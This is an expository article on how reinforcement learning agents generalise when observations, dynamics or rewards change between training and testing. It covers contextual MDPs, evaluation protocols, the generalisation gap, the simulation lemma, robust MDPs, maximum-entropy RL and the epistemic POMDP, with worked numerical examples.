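# How reinforcement learning agents perform when observations, dynamics or rewards change

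## Training environments, test environments and what can change between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its best-known successes include agents that play Go and video games, and controllers for robots and stratospheric balloons. An agent usually learns in one environment, very often a simulator, and then has to work in a different one. The camera may give a different picture, the floor may be more slippery, or the goal may have moved. A high score during training is weak evidence that the agent will perform well after such a change. Researchers have developed theory, experiments and benchmarks to find out when performance carries over.

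Take a simulated robot that has to walk across a room to a target. At each moment the simulator is in some *state*, which comprises the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, its position and the position of the target. The agent chooses an *action*, here a set of torques for the motors. The simulator then computes the next state and issues a *reward*, a number such as the distance gained on the target since the last step, with a penalty for falling over. A run from the starting position to arrival, a fall or a time limit is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks an action from what it observes. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

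G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return.

### Decision processes with a context

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write it as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p) in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a. T(s′ | s, a), the transition function or *dynamics*, gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. p(s₀) is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

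A physical robot cannot observe its full state directly. Its camera gives it pixels, and its joint sensors give it noisy readings. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of possible observations and an *observation function* φ, which maps the true state to what the agent sees. Several states may produce the same observation, so a good policy often needs memory, which a recurrent network can provide by carrying internal values from one step to the next.

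Describing how an agent trains in one environment and is tested in another requires a model of a whole family of environments. Kirk and colleagues use the contextual MDP, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015. It adds a context c that determines which environment in the family the agent is in. For the walking robot, c might include the robot's mass, the floor's friction and colour, and the target's position. In a video game, c might be only the random seed used to generate a level. The starting states, observation function, dynamics and reward may all depend on c, but the set of actions must stay the same. The simulator draws c from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode, and c stays fixed until the episode ends because T assigns probability zero to any transition that would change it. According to *Before We Adapt* (2026), most work on the subject still uses this framework.

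The agent may or may not receive the context as part of its input, and this can determine how much reward it can earn. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy example in which action and context are each 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 exactly when they differ. If both contexts are equally likely, any policy that receives only the state earns one half on average, while a policy that also receives the context can always earn 1. A walking robot that isn't given the floor's friction is less limited, because its feet slip in the first few steps and a policy with memory can use that information.

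### What can change

Repainting the floor of the simulated room or giving the robot a noisier camera changes only the observation function. The right torques are the same as before, but the network receives inputs it wasn't trained on. Reducing the floor's friction or making the robot carry five extra kilograms changes the dynamics. The first image may look exactly as it did in training, but the same torques lead to different states.

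The reward changes when the target moves from the door to the window. A policy can respond to this only if its input indicates the new goal, so experimenters who vary the reward usually have to give the policy a description of the goal. Finally, the robot may start on its back or in a room with different furniture. The physics, sensors and goal stay the same, but the policy has to act in states that it rarely or never visited in training.

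Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, derive nearly the same list from the probability of a single step of interaction, with o for the observation and r for the reward:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The factor p(s) describes the state at the start of an episode, and the dynamics produce each later state from the one before. Four of the factors match the four changes in the walking example. The fifth, p(a | s, o), is the policy, which can also cause problems because the same trained weights may choose different actions when they run at lower numerical precision or on different hardware.

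When two components change at once, one change can mask the other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, the agent initially starts on the left in 70% of episodes, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later it starts there in only 30% of episodes, and the camera mirrors the image. The agent's first observation is "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so it can't tell from first observations alone that the starting states and the observation function have both changed. The difference can show only once the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues advise naming the component that an experiment changed, because success under one change does not establish success under another. In their small grid-world experiments, the ranking of three standard learning algorithms varied with the component changed.

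The evidence is uneven across the four kinds of change. Among 55 environments suited to this kind of test, Kirk and colleagues counted 42 that vary the starting state or level, 29 that vary observations, 20 that vary the reward and 19 that vary the dynamics. They attribute this largely to engineering effort, since rearranging or recolouring objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Papers also differ in what they call an "environment". *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the states, actions and dynamics, and assigns the reward and the starting state to the "task". Work on generalisation often uses it more broadly, so that a room with a new target also counts as a related environment.

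### Noise and lasting shifts

How long a disturbance lasts matters as much as where it enters. Suppose the robot's position sensor has a random error of about 1 cm, redrawn independently at every step. While the robot stands still, averaging 25 readings reduces the error to about 0.2 cm, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If the sensor is instead mounted 1 cm too far to the left, every reading is off by the same 1 cm, and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

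Robotics researchers build this distinction into their simulators. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) models a noisy reading as o = o₀n₀ + n₁ + n₂, where o₀ is the original reading. The simulator draws the scaling error n₀ and the offset n₁ once per episode, and the jitter n₂ at every step. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) keeps masses, friction and damping fixed within each episode, while sensor noise and the duration of each action vary from step to step. In *InsertAnything* (2026), on robots that insert parts into holes, the simulated hole position has an error that stays fixed for the whole episode, with a standard deviation of 1 mm per axis, plus noise that the simulator resamples whenever the observations update.

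*Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023) directly compares observation noise drawn once per episode with noise redrawn at every step. It reports tests of a policy for pushing objects across 1,000 episodes at each noise level. The policy performed well under both kinds of noise, even when the noise was about as large as the precision the task required, but noise drawn once per episode lowered the success rate and slowed the policy more. A little noise redrawn at every step even seemed to help.

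A *feature shift* lasts longer than either, because it separates all of the test from all of the training. The repainted floor is one example, and a subtler one is a change in how features correlate with reward. If every target in training stood on a blue mat, the policy may have learned to walk to blue mats, and nobody will notice until a test puts the mat and the target in different corners.

Randomness can be part of the dynamics from the start, so its presence alone doesn't mean that the environment has changed. Wibowo and colleagues make a related point with obstacles that move one cell per step, where the scene keeps changing under a fixed rule. If the obstacles begin to move two cells per step, or at random, the dynamics have changed. By the same reasoning, adding noise when testing a policy trained without it changes the conditions, even though each disturbance lasts only one step.

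Keeping a context fixed for an episode is a modelling convention, and some researchers drop it in training. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resampled joint friction, masses and similar quantities in simulation about every half second, which is less than the time of one leg swing, and reports that this was much more effective than sampling them once per episode. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) turns the idea into a general training scheme.

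### Same-environment and related-environment tests

For decades, reinforcement learning researchers normally tested agents on the same environments they had trained them on, although testing on the training data counts as a beginner's mistake in most of machine learning. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the theory has no separate training and testing stages, because the agent keeps collecting as much reward as it can. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) give a practical reason in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's actions determine what data it gets, so nobody can evaluate it on a fixed data set, and a simulator supplies unlimited fresh data. Memorising a finite sample therefore seemed a minor concern.

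Whiteson and colleagues were concerned instead about the designer of the learning algorithm. A designer who can run the test environment without limit can tune the algorithm to it. In the extreme case, the designer can submit a fixed policy that is already optimal for that environment, which will outperform every program that has to learn. They proposed drawing several test environments from a distribution, as in a competition where a simulated helicopter had to hover in wind whose speed varied from trial to trial.

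*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which made old Atari video games into a standard benchmark, took a precaution of this kind by tuning its algorithms on five games and reporting results on 50 others. However, each agent trained for 5,000 episodes on one game and then played 500 evaluation episodes of the same game. The new games therefore tested whether the learning algorithm worked on other games, but not whether a trained policy did.

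A program called Brute showed how little such a score can mean. It searches for a good sequence of actions and replays it without looking at the screen. According to Zhang and colleagues, it beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers responded by adding randomness to the evaluation, such as random starting positions or "sticky" actions that sometimes repeat. In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, this randomness did not reliably expose overfitting, but testing agents on mazes held back from training did. Agents reached the best possible reward on their training mazes whether they trained on 10 or 10,000, but those trained on 10 did badly on new ones.

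A *same-environment test* evaluates a policy in the environment, or on the levels, that it trained on. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) defends this test for agents that will only ever work in their training environment, since fitting the policy closely to that environment is then reasonable. Claims that an agent has learned something more general need a *related-environment test*, in which the observations, dynamics, reward or level differ. Foley and colleagues ran such tests in a rebuilt, adjustable version of Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Observers had credited successful agents with a strategy of tunnelling through the wall. The researchers gave two trained agents walls in which a tunnel was complete except for one brick, and varied the tunnel's position. Each agent kept hitting the ball to the part of the screen it usually aimed for, wherever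 the tunnel was. The same agents coped with most new launch angles of the ball, so the failure was specific to one kind of change.

Researchers still test some agents in the same environment they were trained in. *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes running trained policies with frozen weights for 20 episodes under new random seeds. It lists transfer to a different environment as an open question.

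### Test contexts from the training distribution and from outside it

Tests in related environments vary greatly in difficulty. In the contextual MDP, the experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training, C_train, and another for testing, C_test. Both sets may come from the same distribution. For example, the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games, trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range of levels from the same generator, so most test levels are new but of the same kind as the training levels. The test contexts may instead come from a different distribution, as when a policy trained in simulation is run on a physical robot.

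When the experimenter controls the factors directly, test conditions can be classified more finely. Kirk and colleagues imagine training in which friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is *interpolation*, since it lies within the training conditions. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is *extrapolation*. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 falls between these categories, because training included each value but never the two together. They call this *combinatorial interpolation*. They see no reason to expect a standard method to extrapolate correctly to values absent from training, unless the designer builds in prior knowledge or the agent can adapt during the test.

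*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) defines one set of contexts for training, one for interpolation tests and one for extrapolation tests, and keeps the weights fixed during evaluation.

### The generalisation gap

Write R(π, C) for the average return of policy π over the contexts in a set C. Kirk and colleagues define the *generalisation gap* as

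GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Suppose the walking robot trains on floors with friction 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, where policy A earns returns of 90, 94 and 92, an average of 92. On test floors with friction 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, it earns 85, 70 and 55, an average of 70, so its gap is 22. The table compares policy A with a more cautious policy B and with a policy that picks torques at random, which makes the robot fall over at once on any floor.

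| Policy | Average training return | Average test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 70 | 22 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The gap measures only how much performance drops from training to testing, so the random policy, which performs badly in both, has a gap of zero. The gap is also zero whenever C_test and C_train are identical, so a same-environment test cannot measure generalisation in this sense. If the test floors are easier than the training floors, the gap can be negative even for a poor policy.

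Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. Policy A is better by test return, but someone who needs the robot to behave after delivery much as it did in the laboratory might still choose B.

### How much the agent may learn in the test environment

The discussion so far assumes that the policy has had no practice in the test environment. Other research allows some practice or a great deal, and three terms describe the different amounts.

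| Setting | Experience in the test environment before the score counts | What may change there |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generalisation | None | The policy's memory, within one episode |
| Few-shot meta-reinforcement learning | None, or a handful of episodes | Memory or weights, by a learned procedure |
| Transfer learning with further training | From a few interactions to a long training run | Weights, usually by an ordinary learning algorithm |

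Kirk and colleagues define *zero-shot* generalisation as excluding any further training in the test environment and any data from it in advance, but allowing adaptation within an episode. For example, a robot whose policy has memory can shorten its stride after slipping twice on a wet floor, and the test is still zero-shot. They give practical reasons for this strict rule. Training from scratch in the physical world often takes too many trials, and too many dangerous ones, so even an agent that will keep learning has to perform reasonably well when first deployed. If a policy has to pass a costly safety audit, each update would also require another audit.

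*Transfer learning* is the use of what an agent learned in one or more source tasks to learn or perform a target task. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) classifies methods by how many interactions with the target task they need: none, a few, or merely fewer than learning from scratch would take. Zero-shot transfer is therefore one extreme of transfer learning, though Kirk and colleagues observe that work described as transfer learning generally assumes some extra training in the target. One measure of transfer, "jumpstart", is the return before the agent has learned anything from the target, which corresponds to a zero-shot score. Other measures are the return after long training and the time needed to reach a set level of performance. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a claim that a skill "transferred" is hard to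 interpret without knowing which measure the experimenter used.

In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one from its own experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot cook. The cook could train in one kitchen and then continue training in the customer's, but the first stage would not have prepared it for the second. A meta-learning cook instead practises in many kitchens, and the designers score it on how well it cooks after a short time in each, so it can learn, for example, where to look for the pots. This approach requires far more training beforehand, and the cook may perform worse in kitchens unlike any in the training set.

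Two numbers describe such a test. H is the number of episodes the agent spends in the new task, and K is the number of initial episodes that are not scored. With K = 1 and H = 2, the walking robot can explore the room and fall over in the first episode, because only the second is scored. With K = 0, every episode is scored, so exploration has to gain at least as much reward as it loses. If K = 0 and H = 1, the test is the same as a zero-shot test of a policy with memory. Beck and colleagues also describe a many-shot version, in which H is in the hundreds or more and the amount of experience no longer distinguishes meta-learning from other transfer.

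*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes transfer learning from meta-learning by the choice of tasks. It uses "transfer learning" only when the target tasks are outside the distribution of the source tasks, whereas meta-learning usually draws its test tasks from the training distribution. It adds that the two are sometimes closely related in practice.

"Zero-shot reinforcement learning" also has a second, narrower meaning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term for settings where the dynamics stay the same and only the reward changes. The agent receives a new reward function and must immediately produce a suitable policy, without fine-tuning or planning. A walking robot that passes this test can head for any target in its own room, but the test doesn't measure how well it would walk on a wet floor.

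## Theory: what can be proved about a policy in a changed environment

Every guarantee for a changed environment depends on an assumption about how that environment relates to the training one. The simplest assumption is that the two differ only slightly, in which case the simulation lemma bounds how much return a fixed policy can lose.

### The simulation lemma

The *value* V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s. Suppose that two environments have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, that all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that one policy runs in both. In any state, the expected reward differs by at most ε_R between the two. The probabilities of the next states differ by at most ε_P in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Then the values V and V̂ in the two environments satisfy

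|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ·ε_P·R_max/(2(1−γ)²)

Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 to analyse exploration. Their version limited the change in each transition probability, and later work limited the L1 distance between transition distributions instead, as Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

The proof needs only the Bellman equation, V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′). It expresses the value of a state as the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the state that follows. R(s) and P(s′|s) average over the policy's choice of action. Subtracting the same equation for the second environment gives

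V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The reward difference is at most ε_R. In the middle term, the values V(s′) lie between 0 and R_max/(1−γ). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every V(s′) changes nothing, and subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than R_max/(2(1−γ)). The middle term is therefore at most γ·ε_P·R_max/(2(1−γ)). The last term averages the value differences at later states, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest difference at any state. Together,

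D ≤ ε_R + γ·ε_P·R_max/(2(1−γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, unchanged rewards and ε_P = 0.01, the largest possible value is 1/(1−0.99) = 100. An L1 distance of 0.01 means that 0.5% of the probability has moved between next states, because the distance counts each shift twice, once where probability falls and once where it rises. The bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.01²) = 49.5. A policy with a value of 100 in training is guaranteed a value of only 50.5 after 0.5% of the probability moves at each step.

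Part of this looseness comes from the proof. The recursion charges the full error again at every step, even for probability that has already gone astray, so over a long horizon the total error can exceed the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how far the two distributions over states still overlap after t steps. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε_P/2)^t remains. Summing over time gives, for R_max = 1,

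|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P/2))

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and unchanged rewards.

| ε_P | Probability moved per step | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

No smaller bound can hold in general, because a two-state example attains this one. In the example, a robot earns 1 per step while it stands upright. It never falls in the training environment, so its value there is 100. In the changed environment, it has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step and does not get up after a fall, so its value is 66.9.

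The rest of the looseness arises because the bound must cover this worst case. If the robot gets up after ten steps without reward, the transition probabilities change by the same amount, but its value is about 95.5. The lemma also uses the largest change over all states, including states the policy rarely visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version for learned models. It uses the model's average error on the data, plus a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data.

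Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimal in the simulator falls short of the best policy for the real environment by at most twice the bound. In the example, this limit is 66.2 out of 100, even with the tighter formula.

The lemma is even harder to apply to a robot, because nobody knows ε_P in advance and the L1 distance ignores how close two outcomes are. If slightly lower friction in a deterministic simulator shifts the next state by a millimetre, the L1 distance between the old and new next-state distributions is 2, the maximum. The lemma also assumes that the policy acts the same way in a given state before and after the change, so it doesn't cover changes to the observation function.

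### Robust decision processes and their adversary

Robust MDPs replace the single changed environment with a set 𝒫 of transition functions, any of which might be the true one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the approach for planners who estimate transition probabilities from limited data. The objective is

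max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

It describes a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the worst transition function in the set. Iyengar proves that under a condition called rectangularity the Bellman equation has a robust counterpart:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

𝒫(s,a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s.

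Suppose the walking robot has to cross a wet patch. Striding earns a reward of 10 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls, while shuffling always earns 7. Engineers estimate from past crossings that a striding robot stays upright 90% of the time, so striding has an expected reward of 9 and is the best choice under ordinary planning. But if their data are compatible with any figure from 60% to 95%, the robust equation uses the worst case, 60%. Striding is then worth only 6, so the robust policy is to shuffle. If the true figure is 90%, the robust policy earns 2 less per crossing, on average, than striding would. More data would narrow the range, and once its lower end rose above 70%, the robust policy would be to stride too.

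Iyengar builds the uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions, so the designer can choose the level of confidence. The extra computation is small. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe the uncertainty with bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) and report "practically no extra computing cost".

*Rectangularity* means that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for any other. Without it, planning one step at a time no longer gives the true worst case. Iyengar warns that the assumption is not always appropriate. For example, suppose a delivery robot starts in a corridor with two doors, a problem with the same structure as a two-action example by Grand-Clément (2026) in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. One door leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and the robot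 returns to the corridor from either room. The reward is on the left in some buildings and on the right in others, and the robot doesn't know which kind of building it is in. With γ = 0.99, a robot that chose the rewarded door every time would collect a discounted total of 49.7.

| What the adversary may choose | Best return that a policy can guarantee |
|---|---|
| What lies behind each door, separately | 0 |
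| The probability that the paying room is on the left | 24.9 |
| One of the two buildings, for the whole episode | 49.3 |

The top row shows full rectangularity, under which the adversary can put an empty room behind both doors, although no such building exists. Every policy then earns 0 in the worst case, so worst-case reward can't be used to choose between them. The middle row shows a weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, under which the adversary chooses independently in each state but may link its choices for different actions in the same state. One door always leads to a reward, but if the adversary makes each door equally likely to be the right one on every trip, every policy earns half the maximum. In the bottom row, the building stays the same on every trip. The robot tries a door at random, keeps using it if it finds a reward and switches if it doesn't, so on average it loses only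 half a reward, on the first trip. Grand-Clément uses this case to show that the best robust policy may need memory, since a policy without memory can still guarantee only 24.9.

The bottom row matches the contextual MDP, in which the context stays fixed for an episode. This case is hard to compute in general. Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst-case return of even one given policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that even approximating it is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a contractive Bellman operator, which would make repeated one-step planning converge.

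Much recent work therefore looks for sets that are tractable but less pessimistic than fully rectangular ones. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces each planning step to a small number of simpler projection problems for a broad class of s-rectangular sets. Another option, r-rectangularity, describes the transitions through a small number of shared factors that the adversary can vary. Even with better algorithms, someone must still decide what belongs in the set. If no one has ever recorded the robot on ice, a confidence region built from its data may leave ice out. The same decision arises in methods such as EPOpt, which train neural networks against bad cases in a simulator.

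### Robustness from random behaviour

One widely used training method gives some protection without an explicit adversary. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning rewards the policy for being random as well as for doing the task:

maximise E[Σ r(s,a) + α·H(π(·|s))]

H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is zero when the policy is certain of its action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient α sets the weight of this bonus. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, maximizes this objective. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the objective is closely related to a worst-case objective.

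Their result for rewards is the simpler one. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy objective equals, up to a constant, the policy's worst-case return over a particular set of altered rewards. Their smallest example is a single choice between two actions with rewards 2 and 1. The adversary may replace these with r̃₁ and r̃₂, provided that

e^(2−r̃₁) + e^(1−r̃₂) ≤ e^ε

The constant ε limits how much the adversary can lower the rewards. With ε = 1, it can lower one action's reward by almost 1 if it greatly raises the other's, but it can lower both by only about 0.31 each.

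| Policy | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.00 |
| Each action half the time | 1.19 |
| Maximum entropy: action 1 with probability 73% | 1.31 |

The result for dynamics asks more of the designer. To protect a reward r against altered dynamics, the designer has to train with a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T)·log r(s,a) + H[s′|s,a]

T is the number of steps in the episode, and the last term is the entropy of the next state. Maximum-entropy training on r̄ then maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return under r across a set of altered dynamics. The theorem assumes positive rewards and dynamics with finite entropy. When actions are discrete, the adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so a more random policy has a guarantee that covers a larger set of dynamics. If the dynamics are equally noisy in every state, the designer can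 drop the entropy term from r̄. Otherwise, the term is hard to estimate.

Experiments agree with the main prediction. Eysenbach and Levine trained policies to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded almost every time at small displacements. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 cm, and both failed beyond that. In a puck-pushing task, they moved the puck after 20 steps, and only the policy trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large displacements.

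Training on the ordinary reward r gives a guarantee for a different reward, and the set of altered dynamics it covers isn't one of those common in robust control. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the method may fail against the more conventional sets. Their earlier *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse, that for any set of possible rewards, some maximum-entropy problem has a robust policy as its solution. But the reward in that problem is the logarithm of the robust policy, so finding that reward requires solving the robust problem first.

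### The epistemic POMDP

Worst-case analysis gives an unlikely environment as much influence as a likely one. The alternative is to give each possible environment a probability. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) do this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* and show that it changes what a good policy looks like, even when the test environments come from the training distribution.

In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. If it trains on a limited number of zoos, it can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would have done better by looking through the windows. The map contains all the necessary information, but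 a robot that has seen few maps can't reliably extract it.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with a prior probability distribution over MDPs, which is updated as the training data rule out some MDPs and make others more or less likely. Each episode takes place in one MDP drawn from the updated distribution. The agent observes its state but not which MDP it is in, so the problem is partially observable even if every individual MDP is fully observable. This problem is called the *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge rather than randomness in the environment. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected test return.

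In an experiment with images of clothing, the agent sees one image per episode and has to name which of ten categories it belongs to. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again. The episode ends after a correct guess or 20 guesses. Suppose that, given the training data, a new image is a shirt with probability 0.80, a coat with probability 0.15 and a dress with probability 0.05.

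| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Guess "shirt" every time | 4.0 |
| Guess "shirt", then guess at random among all ten | 1.8 |
| Guess at random each time, with fixed probabilities of 59%, 26% and 15% | 1.3 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.25 |

The top figure is 0.2 × 20, because the agent is wrong one time in five and then repeats its mistake until the limit. The bottom figure is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this process of elimination is the best strategy for an agent with memory. Without memory or discounting, the best strategy is to choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being right, which gives the percentages in the third row.

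Once an agent has learned the label of a training image, it can guess correctly the first time, so training gives it no incentive to learn to rule out labels that have proved wrong. Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action, on 10,000 images. On new images, it kept repeating its wrong guesses. It did worse than two variants, one that guessed at random after a first error and one that used elimination, although neither made more mistakes than the DQN on the training images.

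Standard training can fail more severely than this. In one of their constructions, the action "switch" earns 1 per step in the likely environment and loses c per step in the unlikely one, while "stay" always earns 0. If the unlikely environment has probability 1% and c is 199, always switching is optimal in 99% of cases but loses 1 per step on average, twice as much as choosing at random. In another construction, the best policy without memory always takes an action that is optimal in neither of two equally likely environments, because each environment's best action loses a lot of reward in the other.

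General-purpose randomness doesn't solve the problem either, so maximum-entropy training can give only limited help. For example, an agent might have to navigate a tree of left and right turns, 20 levels deep, with the goal equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory flips a coin at the top and then keeps turning the same way, so it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If the policy also has a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each later level, its success rate falls to at most 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 7%. The policy should be random only where the agent is uncertain about the environment, but a uniform entropy bonus rewards randomness in every state.

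Solving the epistemic POMDP exactly is impractical when observations are images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble method called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on a random sample of the training levels drawn with replacement. Each sample represents one guess at the full environment. A penalty keeps every policy close to a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. Disagreement between the four therefore makes the combined policy more random. If three policies turn left with probability 0.9 and the fourth turns right with probability 0.8, the combined policy turns left with probability of only 0.53.

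The experiments compared LEEP with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, on four Procgen games, using the usual 200 training levels and five random seeds. LEEP had clearly higher test return on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble of four separately trained policies without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the ensemble alone doesn't account for all of the gain.

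LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so it can become more random but can't eliminate wrong answers. Bayes-adaptive policies can eliminate them because they update their beliefs during an episode. Ghosh and colleagues describe four samples as a crude approximation. The equality between return in the POMDP and test return holds only if the initial distribution over environments is correct, so it doesn't cover a test environment to which that distribution assigns no probability.

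### How hard it is to find a policy that generalises

Even with unlimited training environments, finding a policy that works in all of them may take too much computation. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies this problem for episodes of H steps with a total reward of at most 1. A version of the simulation lemma limits the difference in a policy's value between two environments to H(ξ_r + ξ_tr), where ξ_r is the largest difference in reward for any state and action, and ξ_tr is the largest difference in transition probabilities, measured as half the L1 distance. If H is 50, transition probabilities are the same and rewards differ by at most 0.0002 per step, a policy's value changes by at most 0.01, so training in any one environment is enough. If rewards differ by 0.02, which is 1/H, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because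 the total reward is already at most 1.

Malik and colleagues prove that the problem can become exponentially hard at about this point. They make conditions very favourable to the learner. All environments have the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and their rewards differ by an amount of order 1/H. One policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment, a condition they call *Weak Proximity*. The learner can draw new environments for free and can simulate any action from any state, and it has an efficient method for solving each environment separately. There are still cases in which any algorithm needs a number of simulated steps of the order of

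min(|A|^H, 2^d)

to have an even chance of finding a policy within 1/4 of the best linear policy on average. |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions and 50 steps, |A|^H is about 10¹⁵.

The proof uses a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end. Small differences in reward are enough to make the one path that works in all environments hard to find, even though each environment is easy to solve on its own. The same lower bound holds if the rewards are identical and the transition probabilities differ by an amount of order 1/H. It also applies to meta-reinforcement learning. In these cases, an agent must train for exponentially many steps before it can solve a new environment substantially faster than by starting from scratch.

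The problem becomes tractable under a stronger condition, *Strong Proximity*, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal in every environment from every state, not just the starting state. Suppose one route to the door works in every room. If the right way back to that route after a wrong turn depends on the room, only Weak Proximity holds. Strong Proximity holds if one rule also works after every wrong turn in every room.

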